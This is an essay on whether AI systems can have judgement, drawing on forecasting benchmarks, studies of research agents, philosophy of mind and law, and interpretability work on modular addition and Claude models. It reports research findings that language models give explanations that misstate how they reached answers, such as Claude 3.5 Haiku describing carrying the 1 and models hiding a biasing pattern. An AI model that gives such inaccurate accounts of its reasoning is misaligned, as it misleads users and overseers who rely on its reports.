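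ForecastBench, a continuing test that ranks AI systems against people, gives a similar result. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, still ranks first, but that the lead over the top few AI systems is no longer statistically significant. This doesn't prove that those systems are equally good. The comparison is also indirect, because ForecastBench last surveyed its superforecasters in 2024, on different questions. Lightning Rod sells forecasting AI and has its own system in the ranking.

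Some papers claim that models match human forecasters, based on backtests, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, argues against trusting these claims because news of the outcome can leak into the model's training data or search results. In one backtest of 177 questions, a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. But the researchers had corrected the model's probabilities with a fitted formula and had not done the same for the crowd. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Even the corrected model's lead of 0.0018 was smaller than the 0.0065 gap that would typically separate the two equally good forecasters above after 177 questions.

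Live tournaments avoid the leak, and their results support the view that the best bots are now close to the best human forecasters. But someone other than the entrants has already decided which events are worth forecasting and defined exactly what counts as a yes.

### Research projects

Researchers have to make those choices themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do so. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

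Kirgis and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions. One was about the personas, or characters, that language models take on, and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for, as might happen when a hospital opens a children's ward. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, powerful processors and web access. People fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no help with the research.

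The agents did all the engineering, but the papers they produced were poor. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
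| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents went wrong after forming their first hypotheses, which the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped after five hours, having tried one. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small tests with artificial data. With 110 hours left, it gave up looking for a detector and set out to argue that none could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

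The agents also had plenty of warning. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, though it mixed the fatal ones in with trivial ones. The agents responded by adding qualifications and claiming less. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

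When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way, though it used up its whole budget in just over two days. So the failure occurs in more than one company's model. But the study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself uncontrollably. The co-authors disagree about whether to call the fault poor judgement, lack of creativity or getting locked into an early belief.

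In August 2026 the Italian site TecnoAndroid reported on a study of whether AI can tell when to persist with a line of work and when to drop it. The site did not name the study, but the description fits the one by Kirgis and colleagues, so the report is probably not separate evidence. TecnoAndroid also said that greater size alone will not cure the fault in later versions. Kirgis and colleagues do not claim this. They call their evidence early, and they found that the same model did better when allowed more reasoning. Both companies have released stronger models since.

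OpenAI gives a more favourable account of its own agents. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's account is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because a system given a well-defined task does not have to decide what is worth finding out.

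Other evidence suggests that the ideas are a weakness. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so the ratings are a biased measure of quality. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that a suspected effect does not exist, which people propose more freely. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did reach negative results, but only after their positive ideas had failed. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) reported on a much larger trial, with 900 agents in 35 laboratories. The agents' research was rigorous but less novel than people's, and they still needed human guidance.

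The agents made different mistakes, but all of them involved misjudging how much the evidence showed. The materials scientist Anoop Krishnan, quoted in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, found that agents kept a hypothesis even when clear evidence counted against it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped their best hypotheses too soon, after weak tests, but then kept to a poor overall plan for too long.

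### Feedback and the choice of question

Models come closest to experts, or beat them, on tasks where the right answer eventually becomes known and there are many past cases to learn from. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's two conditions for sound intuition, reliable signs and good feedback, also seem to apply to learned systems. Diagnosis and short-term forecasting meet these conditions fairly well. Open-ended research meets them less well, because a project may take months and reviewers often disagree about the result. Kirgis and colleagues note that two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

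Scarce feedback cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people face it too. A scientist may finish only a few dozen projects in a career and still learn when to give one up. Either people need fewer examples, or they also get feedback before a project ends, for instance from a supervisor who tells them in the second week that they have too little data.

If the second explanation is right, developers should be able to improve a model's judgement by giving it feedback on smaller decisions, and there is some evidence that they can. Evans trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. The trained model predicted expert opinion up to 27 per cent better than the leading models did, and was about as consistent with the experts as human peer reviewers are. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) studies decisions within long tasks, using records of finished tasks to find points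 where an agent could have gone in either of two directions. A model had to choose a direction before seeing the recorded outcome, which showed which one was better. The paper reports that training can teach models this kind of judgement, and that agents with better judgement at these points completed more tasks.

In both studies, however, someone else had set out the options. Evans' model rated existing ideas, and the models in *The Tasteful Agent* chose at forks that the researchers had found. An agent working on a project has to notice the fork itself, and one of the options may be something nobody has suggested. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction in February 2026. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks the ability to form the right questions and hypotheses separates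 "great scientists from good scientists", and that AI does not yet have it.

An agent may also judge correctly when asked but fail to act on its judgement. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that answered questions by searching a source which, in some tests, returned nothing useful. When the researchers asked separately about those results, the models called them useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Most of the models also usually recognised a useful paragraph, so they were not just dismissing everything. Yet after five results in a row that they had called useless, the smaller agents stopped searching and answered in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, and a larger one, Qwen3-32B, did so in 6 per cent.

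The researchers could largely correct this with a rule. When they enforced a stopping rule, each further useless result made a small agent 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to answer, rather than one or two points less likely. These were small open models, and stronger ones may do better. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which ran on far more capable models, made a similar mistake when they kept revising papers that their own reviewer kept rejecting. The small agents had not learned when to stop and answer, which an experienced person would call part of judgement, but a programmer could add this with one line of code.

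## Is matching an expert's decisions the same as having judgement?

Suppose that for several years a hospital's system called the doctor to exactly the patients an experienced nurse would have worried about. Most people would agree that it decided well. Some philosophers would still deny that it had judgement, and others think no machine could keep up such a record. Their arguments are easier to assess if we ask separately whether the system can decide well, whether it understands what is at stake for the patient, and whether anyone can hold it answerable for a mistake.

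Understanding the stakes of a decision and being accountable for it do not always go with deciding well. A newly qualified nurse may understand that a patient could die, and be accountable for what she does, but still decide badly. A guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic decides well, but nobody would hold it legally responsible if it got this wrong.

### Can a computer model a mind?

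Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that machines will never decide as well as people do outside narrow tasks. They base this claim, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), on the physics of complex systems:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the living brain and body.
2. Nobody can produce a mathematical model that reliably predicts how such a system will behave.
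3. Engineers can build a machine with a certain ability only if they have such a model of it.
4. So engineers cannot build a machine with human intelligence.

They use "complex", as distinct from merely complicated, for a system that evolves, draws energy from outside and responds to its context, and in which tiny differences in the present state can become large ones later. A long record of such a system's past is also a poor guide to its future. A week of roulette spins shows what next week's spins will be like, but a week of someone's conversations doesn't show what next week's will be like, because one piece of news can change what everybody talks about.

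Step 2 may well be true of the brain, but step 3 is doubtful. Copying a skill does not require modelling the brain that has it. Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon without a model of a backgammon player's brain, and AlphaGo's makers built it without a model of Lee Sedol's. They needed only a measure of success and a way to adjust the weights. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but they call it narrow because it cannot solve new kinds of problems. They think the same of language models because the training text, though enormous, is finite.

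They also argue that no training data could prepare a machine for real conversation, because after a few exchanges the possible conversations outnumber the stars in the galaxy. The count is right. With 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, four turns allow 1,000⁴, or a trillion, conversations, which is more than the few hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. But a learned system does not have to be trained on every case. The chess network that played without search solved nearly all its test puzzles, although very few of them were in its training data. Only tests can show whether networks generalise as well in conversation.

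Landgrebe and Smith name tasks they think no machine will manage, such as looking after young children in a playground or silencing a heckler with a witty reply. A robot that looked after children in a playground for a year as safely as a good carer would be strong evidence against their claim. But they decided that ChatGPT had changed nothing, and classed it as narrow too, so it is unclear how many tasks a machine would have to master before they gave up the claim.

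### Knowledge that belongs to a society

The sociologist Harry Collins has a more specific reason for doubt. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguished tacit knowledge that depends on the body from tacit knowledge that belongs to a society. Balancing on a bicycle takes the bodily kind, and a robot can do it. Riding in traffic also requires knowing when local drivers will give way, which people learn by living there. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge.

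Collins spent 45 years studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves. He sent some of them a paper in which a university physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, report that one physicist called the paper professionally done, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations. Yet the physicists chose not to follow it up, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and they recognised a typical cranky attack on relativity. They had learned what to ignore largely by talking to one another.

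Collins and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, argue that new knowledge at first exists mainly in such talk, while language models learn from writing. The models should therefore fail on matters people have not yet written about. Collins and Thorne think that the models often improve because people have written more, not because the models reason better.

To test this, Collins and Thorne adapted the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the players were survivors of an apocalypse, who might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. For someone who wants a goat, keeping the first box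 is right two times out of three. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 models, and all of them recommended switching. None considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, although all ten people whose answers they used did.

The contrast is striking, but the test was small and loosely controlled. Collins and Thorne had 14 human answers and discarded four, two of them for giving no reasons. The question also leaves out what the contestant wants, so the models made a questionable assumption rather than a mistake in logic. Still, recognising that the apocalypse might matter is the kind of judgement about relevance that Dreyfus thought programs lacked.

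Collins and Thorne say that later success on this puzzle would not count against their argument. Their precedent is from 2023, when the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the puzzle were glass, and it still recommended switching, though the contestant could have seen the car. Later versions answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think the models had been trained on discussions of Fraser's example, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

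It is reasonable to discount success on a published puzzle, but Collins and Thorne's view can still be tested fairly with unpublished ones. They report one such test, in which Collins made up a version with solid doors where the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they do not know how. Presumably there was no written discussion of that version to copy, so the result is a small piece of evidence against their view.

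Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, makes a similar argument about morality. He suggests that small children learn what truth is because their families call the same thing by the same name every time. A language model starts instead with the internet, which contains every opinion alongside its opposite, and developers try to add values afterwards. The argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious, because Collins thinks a conscious newborn who could miraculously read, and who had only the internet to learn from, would not form a stable picture of the world either.

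The best reply is that whether someone has an ability doesn't depend on how they acquired it. A woman who learned good manners from novels still has them if she can also cope with situations the novels left out. Collins partly accepts this. He thinks a machine that could understand speech and recognise objects might one day grow up in a family. He also thinks critics should say what machines will never do without such an upbringing, so that everyone learns something if the critics are wrong. A machine that had learned only from text, but reliably told the truth and behaved well in unfamiliar situations, would be strong evidence against him.

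*More problems of large language models* (2026), which also draws on the sociology of knowledge, sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the models' sources of information. The list helps show where current models decide badly, but it cannot show whether a model that decided well would have judgement.

Peter Denning also stresses culture, but he thinks people hold it in their bodies. According to Taylor & Francis, he lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and things, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. As evidence that nobody can encode such knowledge, he cites Cyc, a project that collected 25 million common-sense statements over 40 years but did not give expert systems enough common sense to make them experts.

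Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write down common sense, but a system that learns needs only examples of a skill. A violinist who cannot explain how she plays can still make a recording, which a computer stores as numbers. Collins's own career suggests that people can acquire much of a culture without its physical skills. He was never a physicist, but in two tests he answered questions about gravitational waves well enough to pass for one.

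Denning predicts that larger language models will never show thought indistinguishable from a person's, which he takes to be the aim of Turing's test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a model, then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it had been told to play a certain character. Five minutes is too short to explore a culture deeply. But Denning also denies that an imitation game can confirm machine intelligence, so a much longer test would probably not change his mind.

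### Do computers care?

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He thought nobody can fully understand a story about guilt or self-respect without caring about such things in their own life.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, developed this remark in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished judgement from reckoning, by which he meant skill at calculation. Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his definition of judgement as dispassionate thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. His argument has roughly these steps:

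1. To judge how things are, a system must treat its own representations as being about a world that may show them to be wrong.
2. It can do this only if it cares whether they are right.
3. Nothing matters to present-day computers.
4. So present-day computers reckon but do not judge.

Suppose a monitor shows no pulse while the patient is chatting to his wife. The nurse knows the reading is supposed to describe the patient, so she looks for a loose wire. In Cantwell Smith's view, a reckoning system may process the reading perfectly but has no commitment to the patient.

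In a review of Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Schrier (2021) goes further and claims that no existing algorithm could balk at an impossible input. This is wrong. Simple programs reject a negative pulse rate, and in the Kenyan trial GPT-4o raised alerts when a clinical officer's entries looked mistaken. Cantwell Smith could accept both examples, because he argues that the programmers and patients care about the error while the program doesn't.

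Schrier also suggests that machines lack judgement because they have no body to suffer the consequences. But having something to lose is different from caring about getting a decision right. A judge with a financial stake in a case must hand it to a colleague, because the stake makes her judgement less trustworthy. And the nurse will not die if she misses a warning sign, but she cares about the patient who might. So even if judgement requires caring, a machine may not need to be at risk itself.

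Cantwell Smith did not think that being artificial prevents a machine from having judgement. Schrier notes that he was sympathetic to the view that minds are wholly physical and left open the possibility of a genuinely intelligent machine. But he thought that none of the approaches engineers had proposed would produce one.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that something is a belief, a pain or a judgement because of the role it plays, meaning its causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of. An artificial heart, for example, does a heart's job although it is made of plastic and metal. On this view, anything that fully plays the role of judgement is judgement.

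Caring would also have a role, because it makes the nurse check a reading that looks too convenient, admit that she was wrong, and notice when a rule is harming the patient it was meant to protect. A functionalist would say that if a machine did all this for the same kinds of reasons, it would care in every way that matters to judgement. Anyone who disagreed would need to explain what the machine lacked and why judgement requires it.

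But functionalists don't have to accept that matching an expert's decisions is enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It could talk as well as a person by looking up each reply, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. Most functionalists can agree, because the role of a thought includes its effects on other thoughts, and the machine has only a list of replies. Nobody could build such a machine, but real systems can also reach the right answers in the wrong way, as the program that learned from pneumonia records did. Researchers therefore need to test a system on unfamiliar cases and examine how it reaches its decisions to find out whether it has judgement.

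Some behaviour of current systems fits Cantwell Smith's view. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept polishing papers that their own reviewer kept rejecting, whereas a scientist who cared about the answer might have started again. Newer systems may overcome this fault. If caring shows in behaviour, a long record of checking, correcting and refusing in new situations would count against step 3. But if caring requires feeling, no behaviour could settle the matter, and the dispute is about consciousness. Mitchell thinks chatbots can talk about their desires but have no self for which anything is at stake.

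Michael Polanyi believed that even an amoeba has a simple kind of tacit knowledge, because it has a centre that coordinates its actions. In *Knowing your robot*, Héder (2026) uses Polanyi's own reasoning to argue that an autonomous robot must have tacit knowledge at least at the level of an animal, because it too has such a centre and can do far more than it can explain. He thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that robots have tacit knowledge because they are not alive.

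This is a good reply to those who think no machine can have tacit knowledge, but it does little to show that a robot could have a nurse's judgement. Héder also thinks we should place some trust in our sense of whether a machine is intelligent, if we have studied its body, code and behaviour for long enough. He admits that quick impressions often mislead us.

### Why must Tom pay Chris?

A patient mainly wants the nurse to be right, but a person who loses in court is also entitled to know why. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that AI systems could not give valid legal decisions even if they matched a good human judge's word for word.

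He imagines a Martian who knows where every particle is and can use this to predict perfectly what a human judge's ruling would say. A second creature, the syntax monster, predicts rulings just as perfectly from patterns in earlier texts. Each takes over as judge and rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why and they truthfully describe how they reached the ruling, the Martian can only talk about particles, and the monster can only talk about which characters tend to follow which. Neither answer gives even a bad reason why Tom should pay.

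Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that a judge's decision must rest on a normative reason, meaning one that at least tries to show what ought to happen. He thinks AI systems that work from data rest their decisions on correlations instead. His standard for judges is low, since a judge can meet it just by saying that there is a rule, even a foolish one. Oddly, an old-fashioned program that applied hand-written legal rules would therefore seem to come closer to his standard than a learned system that handled hard cases much better.

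The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that if an AI judge can justify its rulings persuasively in writing, people will have little reason to prefer a human judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that reasons written to support a decision may have played no part in reaching it. He adds that when the law allows more than one outcome, as it does in many cases, a ruling has authority partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons.

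Experiments support his worry about reasons given after a decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. People do this too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position.

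Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human judges were shown to lack reasons, this would count against them but not in favour of machines. He also thinks that human reasoning is more than the activity of brain cells, while an algorithm is only the activity of circuits. A functionalist would reject that contrast. If brain cells that respond only to chemistry and electricity can together weigh a reason, anyone who claims that a network of multiplications cannot needs a further argument.

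His claim that AI systems only predict what people would consider right is also too broad. It fits a program that learns from moderators which posts to remove, but not AlphaGo, which played move 37 even though it had estimated that a human was very unlikely to play it.

One way to test whether a reason matters to a decision is to change the reason and see if the decision changes. GPT-4o's rulings in Posner and Saran's war crimes case changed with the precedent. If rulings tracked legal reasons like this across many new cases, and researchers could trace the reasons' influence inside the network, it would be hard to argue that the reasons had no effect on the rulings. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would probably not be persuaded, because he already assumes for the sake of argument that the machine rules perfectly, and he treats reliance on correlations as inherent to AI. His opponents would have to show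 that a process can be both statistical and responsive to reasons.

He finds the objection about juries harder to answer, because they decide serious cases in secret and give no reasons. He suggests that jurors settle only facts, or that each juror has a reason of her own, but he is not sure that either reply works. If neither does, he would limit his argument to trials without a jury.

### Decisions that belong to people

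Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought people should make some decisions themselves, however skilful machines became. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients.

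Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he gave two arguments. One was that people gain wisdom from living a human life, which a computer does not have, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" matters because the conclusion depends on what computers lack. A machine that gave wise advice in many unfamiliar situations would weaken his case, although he thought that even a very intelligent machine would remain alien to human concerns.

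His other argument is about respect. Some work consists partly in one person attending to another, and a machine that does the work leaves that part out. A patient who learns from a screen that he is dying may receive accurate news, but not the attention another person owes him. Measuring the machine's accuracy couldn't refute this argument, because it is about how people should treat one another. But it would be harder to insist that respect requires a person if well-informed patients, given the choice, consistently preferred the machine.

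Reserving a decision for people also does harm when too few people are available to make it. The clinical officers in Kenya often had no senior colleague to ask, and so would have had no advice without the model. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers the same objection about courts and replies that long delays come from underfunding, a political choice that governments could reverse. He may be right, but defendants awaiting trial now still face those delays.

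Experts are also answerable for their decisions. A hospital can ask a nurse for her reasons, blame her and, if necessary, stop her from practising, and it expects this to matter to her. Engineers can retrain a system or switch it off, but this is a repair rather than a punishment unless it matters to the system. So if Cantwell Smith is right that computers don't care, they cannot be answerable as people are, even when their decisions are perfect.

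A hospital can take responsibility for its system, as it does for a faulty scanner, and put a person in charge of the decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi doubts that this would work for judges. A human judge who reconsidered every case properly would make the machine redundant, while a tired or overworked one might approve whatever it wrote. This is less of a problem on a ward, because a nurse can often check an alert by going to look at the patient, which takes much less time than watching every patient all night.

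## In what sense does a trained network follow a procedure?

In a learned system, "procedure" can refer to things at four different levels. The claim that machines carry out procedures is therefore ambiguous, though it seems safe because a computer only carries out instructions. A hospital's network for forecasting which patients will deteriorate has all four levels.

| Level | In the hospital's network | Where it comes from |
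|---|---|---|
| Training program | Adjusts the weights to reduce the error on past patients | Engineers write it |
| Arithmetic | Multiplies a patient's readings by the weights and adds, layer by layer | Engineers specify the operations, and training supplies the weights |
| Learned method | Picks out whatever patterns in the readings the weights treat as danger | Nobody writes it |
| Visible conduct | Sounds the alert for some patients and not for others | It results from the arithmetic and the patient's readings |

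An expert system such as MYCIN used specialists' rules as its method, and anyone could open the program and read them. In a trained network, engineers can know every multiplication without knowing the method. A clerk with enough paper could work through the arithmetic for one patient and get the network's forecast. He would be following a procedure in the strict sense, but he would not find out whether the network relied on the patient's breathing or on something irrelevant, such as the patient's ward.

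Watching the network's behavior doesn't settle this either. If it has sounded the alert for every patient with a pulse above 120, it may contain something like the rule "sound the alert when the pulse is above 120", or it may respond to something else that usually comes with a fast pulse.

Machines therefore do carry out procedures when they run the training program and the arithmetic. But the claim that a machine can only have abilities somebody could write down is about the method the network learns, which nobody writes in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internal workings of trained networks to try to find out whether people can write that method down afterwards.

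### A network that adds by turning a circle

Their clearest success is with a small network described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The network was a single-layer transformer, and its task was addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

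The network learned to treat each number as an angle. An ordinary clock shows how this works. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which together fix a point on a circle, and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

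The cosines of 240 and 210 degrees are −0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The cosine of the sum is therefore 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and its sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which is where the hour hand points seven hours after eight.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer scores 1. On the clock, 2 and 4 would each score 0.87, but with 113 numbers around the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 and almost tie with the right one. The network avoids this by adding up scores from five circles. Going up by one number turns the angle by 14 steps on the first circle and by 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others, where each step is 1/113 of a full turn. If all five circles count equally, the right answer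 scores 5, and the number next to it scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network worked this way. The numbers it used to represent its inputs rose and fell in regular waves, at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The trigonometric formulas also appeared in the weights. In the formula for the cosine of a sum, two products have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and for one frequency the researchers measured coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6.

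The best evidence came from changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its error by 70 per cent. When the researchers blocked the part of the signal that carried the five frequencies, the error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would have scored by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

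For about the first 1,400 passes through the training examples, the network memorised answers and did badly on pairs it had not seen. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually developed the angle method, but its performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped to nearly 100 per cent only when the network lost its memorised answers. This happened because the training program also shrank all the weights a little at each step, and the angle method needed smaller weights than memorisation did.

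The engineers wrote a program that reduces errors and shrinks weights, and it produced a trigonometric procedure that none of them had written. This is a procedure in nearly the same sense as long division is. But Nanda and colleagues wrote it down, so it does not show that a network can have a skill nobody could ever state.

### Different methods for the same task

Networks can give the same answers by different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced quite different mechanisms for the same modular addition. Testing only the answers would not have revealed the difference. But the angle method also appears outside transformers that read symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and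 trigonometric formulas in a network that receives the numbers as pictures and draws the answer.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number turn multiplication into addition on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3², 6 to 3³ and 5 to 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, you add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, and 12 − 7 = 5. Researchers had looked for waves in these networks, as they had for addition, but they found every frequency at once and suspected a less intelligible method. The waves became simple when they listed the numbers by exponent instead of by size.

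Seymour Papert used his cube-sorting machine to illustrate the mistake of looking for a method in the wrong terms. But a network may not have a neat method to find, whatever terms we use. For example, the addition network had little more than a table of answers during its first 1,400 passes.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models are far harder to analyse, partly because each unit takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. They checked the results by suppressing or replacing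 features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path used only the last digits, and in effect looked up that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

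The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic questions. The model used it to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it could work out the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The tracing showed the same two paths as before and no sign of this method.

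The model also sometimes plans ahead, although producing one token at a time makes it look as if it is improvising. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the final word, "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. The researchers inserted features for a different final word in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the new word 70 per cent of the time. They found such planning in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed it in the rest.

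### Tacit knowledge or a false report?

The model's skill at adding fits the usual description of tacit knowledge. Its answers show the skill, but its explanation of how it adds leaves out both the rough estimate and the separate calculation of the last digit. Polanyi's cyclist similarly steers by a rule he has never heard of.

A cyclist who doesn't know how he balances will usually admit it, but the model said it had carried the 1, a method it had not used. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned the explanations by imitating its training text, where people who add 36 and 59 carry the 1. The model's explanation is therefore better evidence of what people write about addition than of what happens inside the model. The question may also have been ambiguous. If it was a request to justify the answer, the reply was a good one,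 because carrying the 1 does give 95.

People also give false accounts of themselves, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice between identical stockings. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's explanation with choice blindness. In the best-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph, and many then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Dehaene and Naccache, both neuroscientists, add that there is still only thin evidence of a similar gap between what language models do and how they explain it.

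So the model can have tacit knowledge and also give a false report. Its adding is a counterpart of tacit knowledge, if a machine's skill can count as knowledge at all, and its explanation is a false report about how it adds. The false report matters more for a hospital, because a nurse who asks a language model why it recommended calling the doctor may get only the sort of reason a good doctor would write down.

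### Words the model is ready to say

If a model's reports can be wrong, it would help to know which of its internal processes it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for these processes in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change in the layer's internal numbers would alter the chance of the model producing each word, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The resulting tool, called the Jacobian lens, turns a layer's state into a list of words which that state makes the model more likely to produce.

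These words often appear in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a model being asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the network, and the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6, so it was using the pattern to reach its answer.

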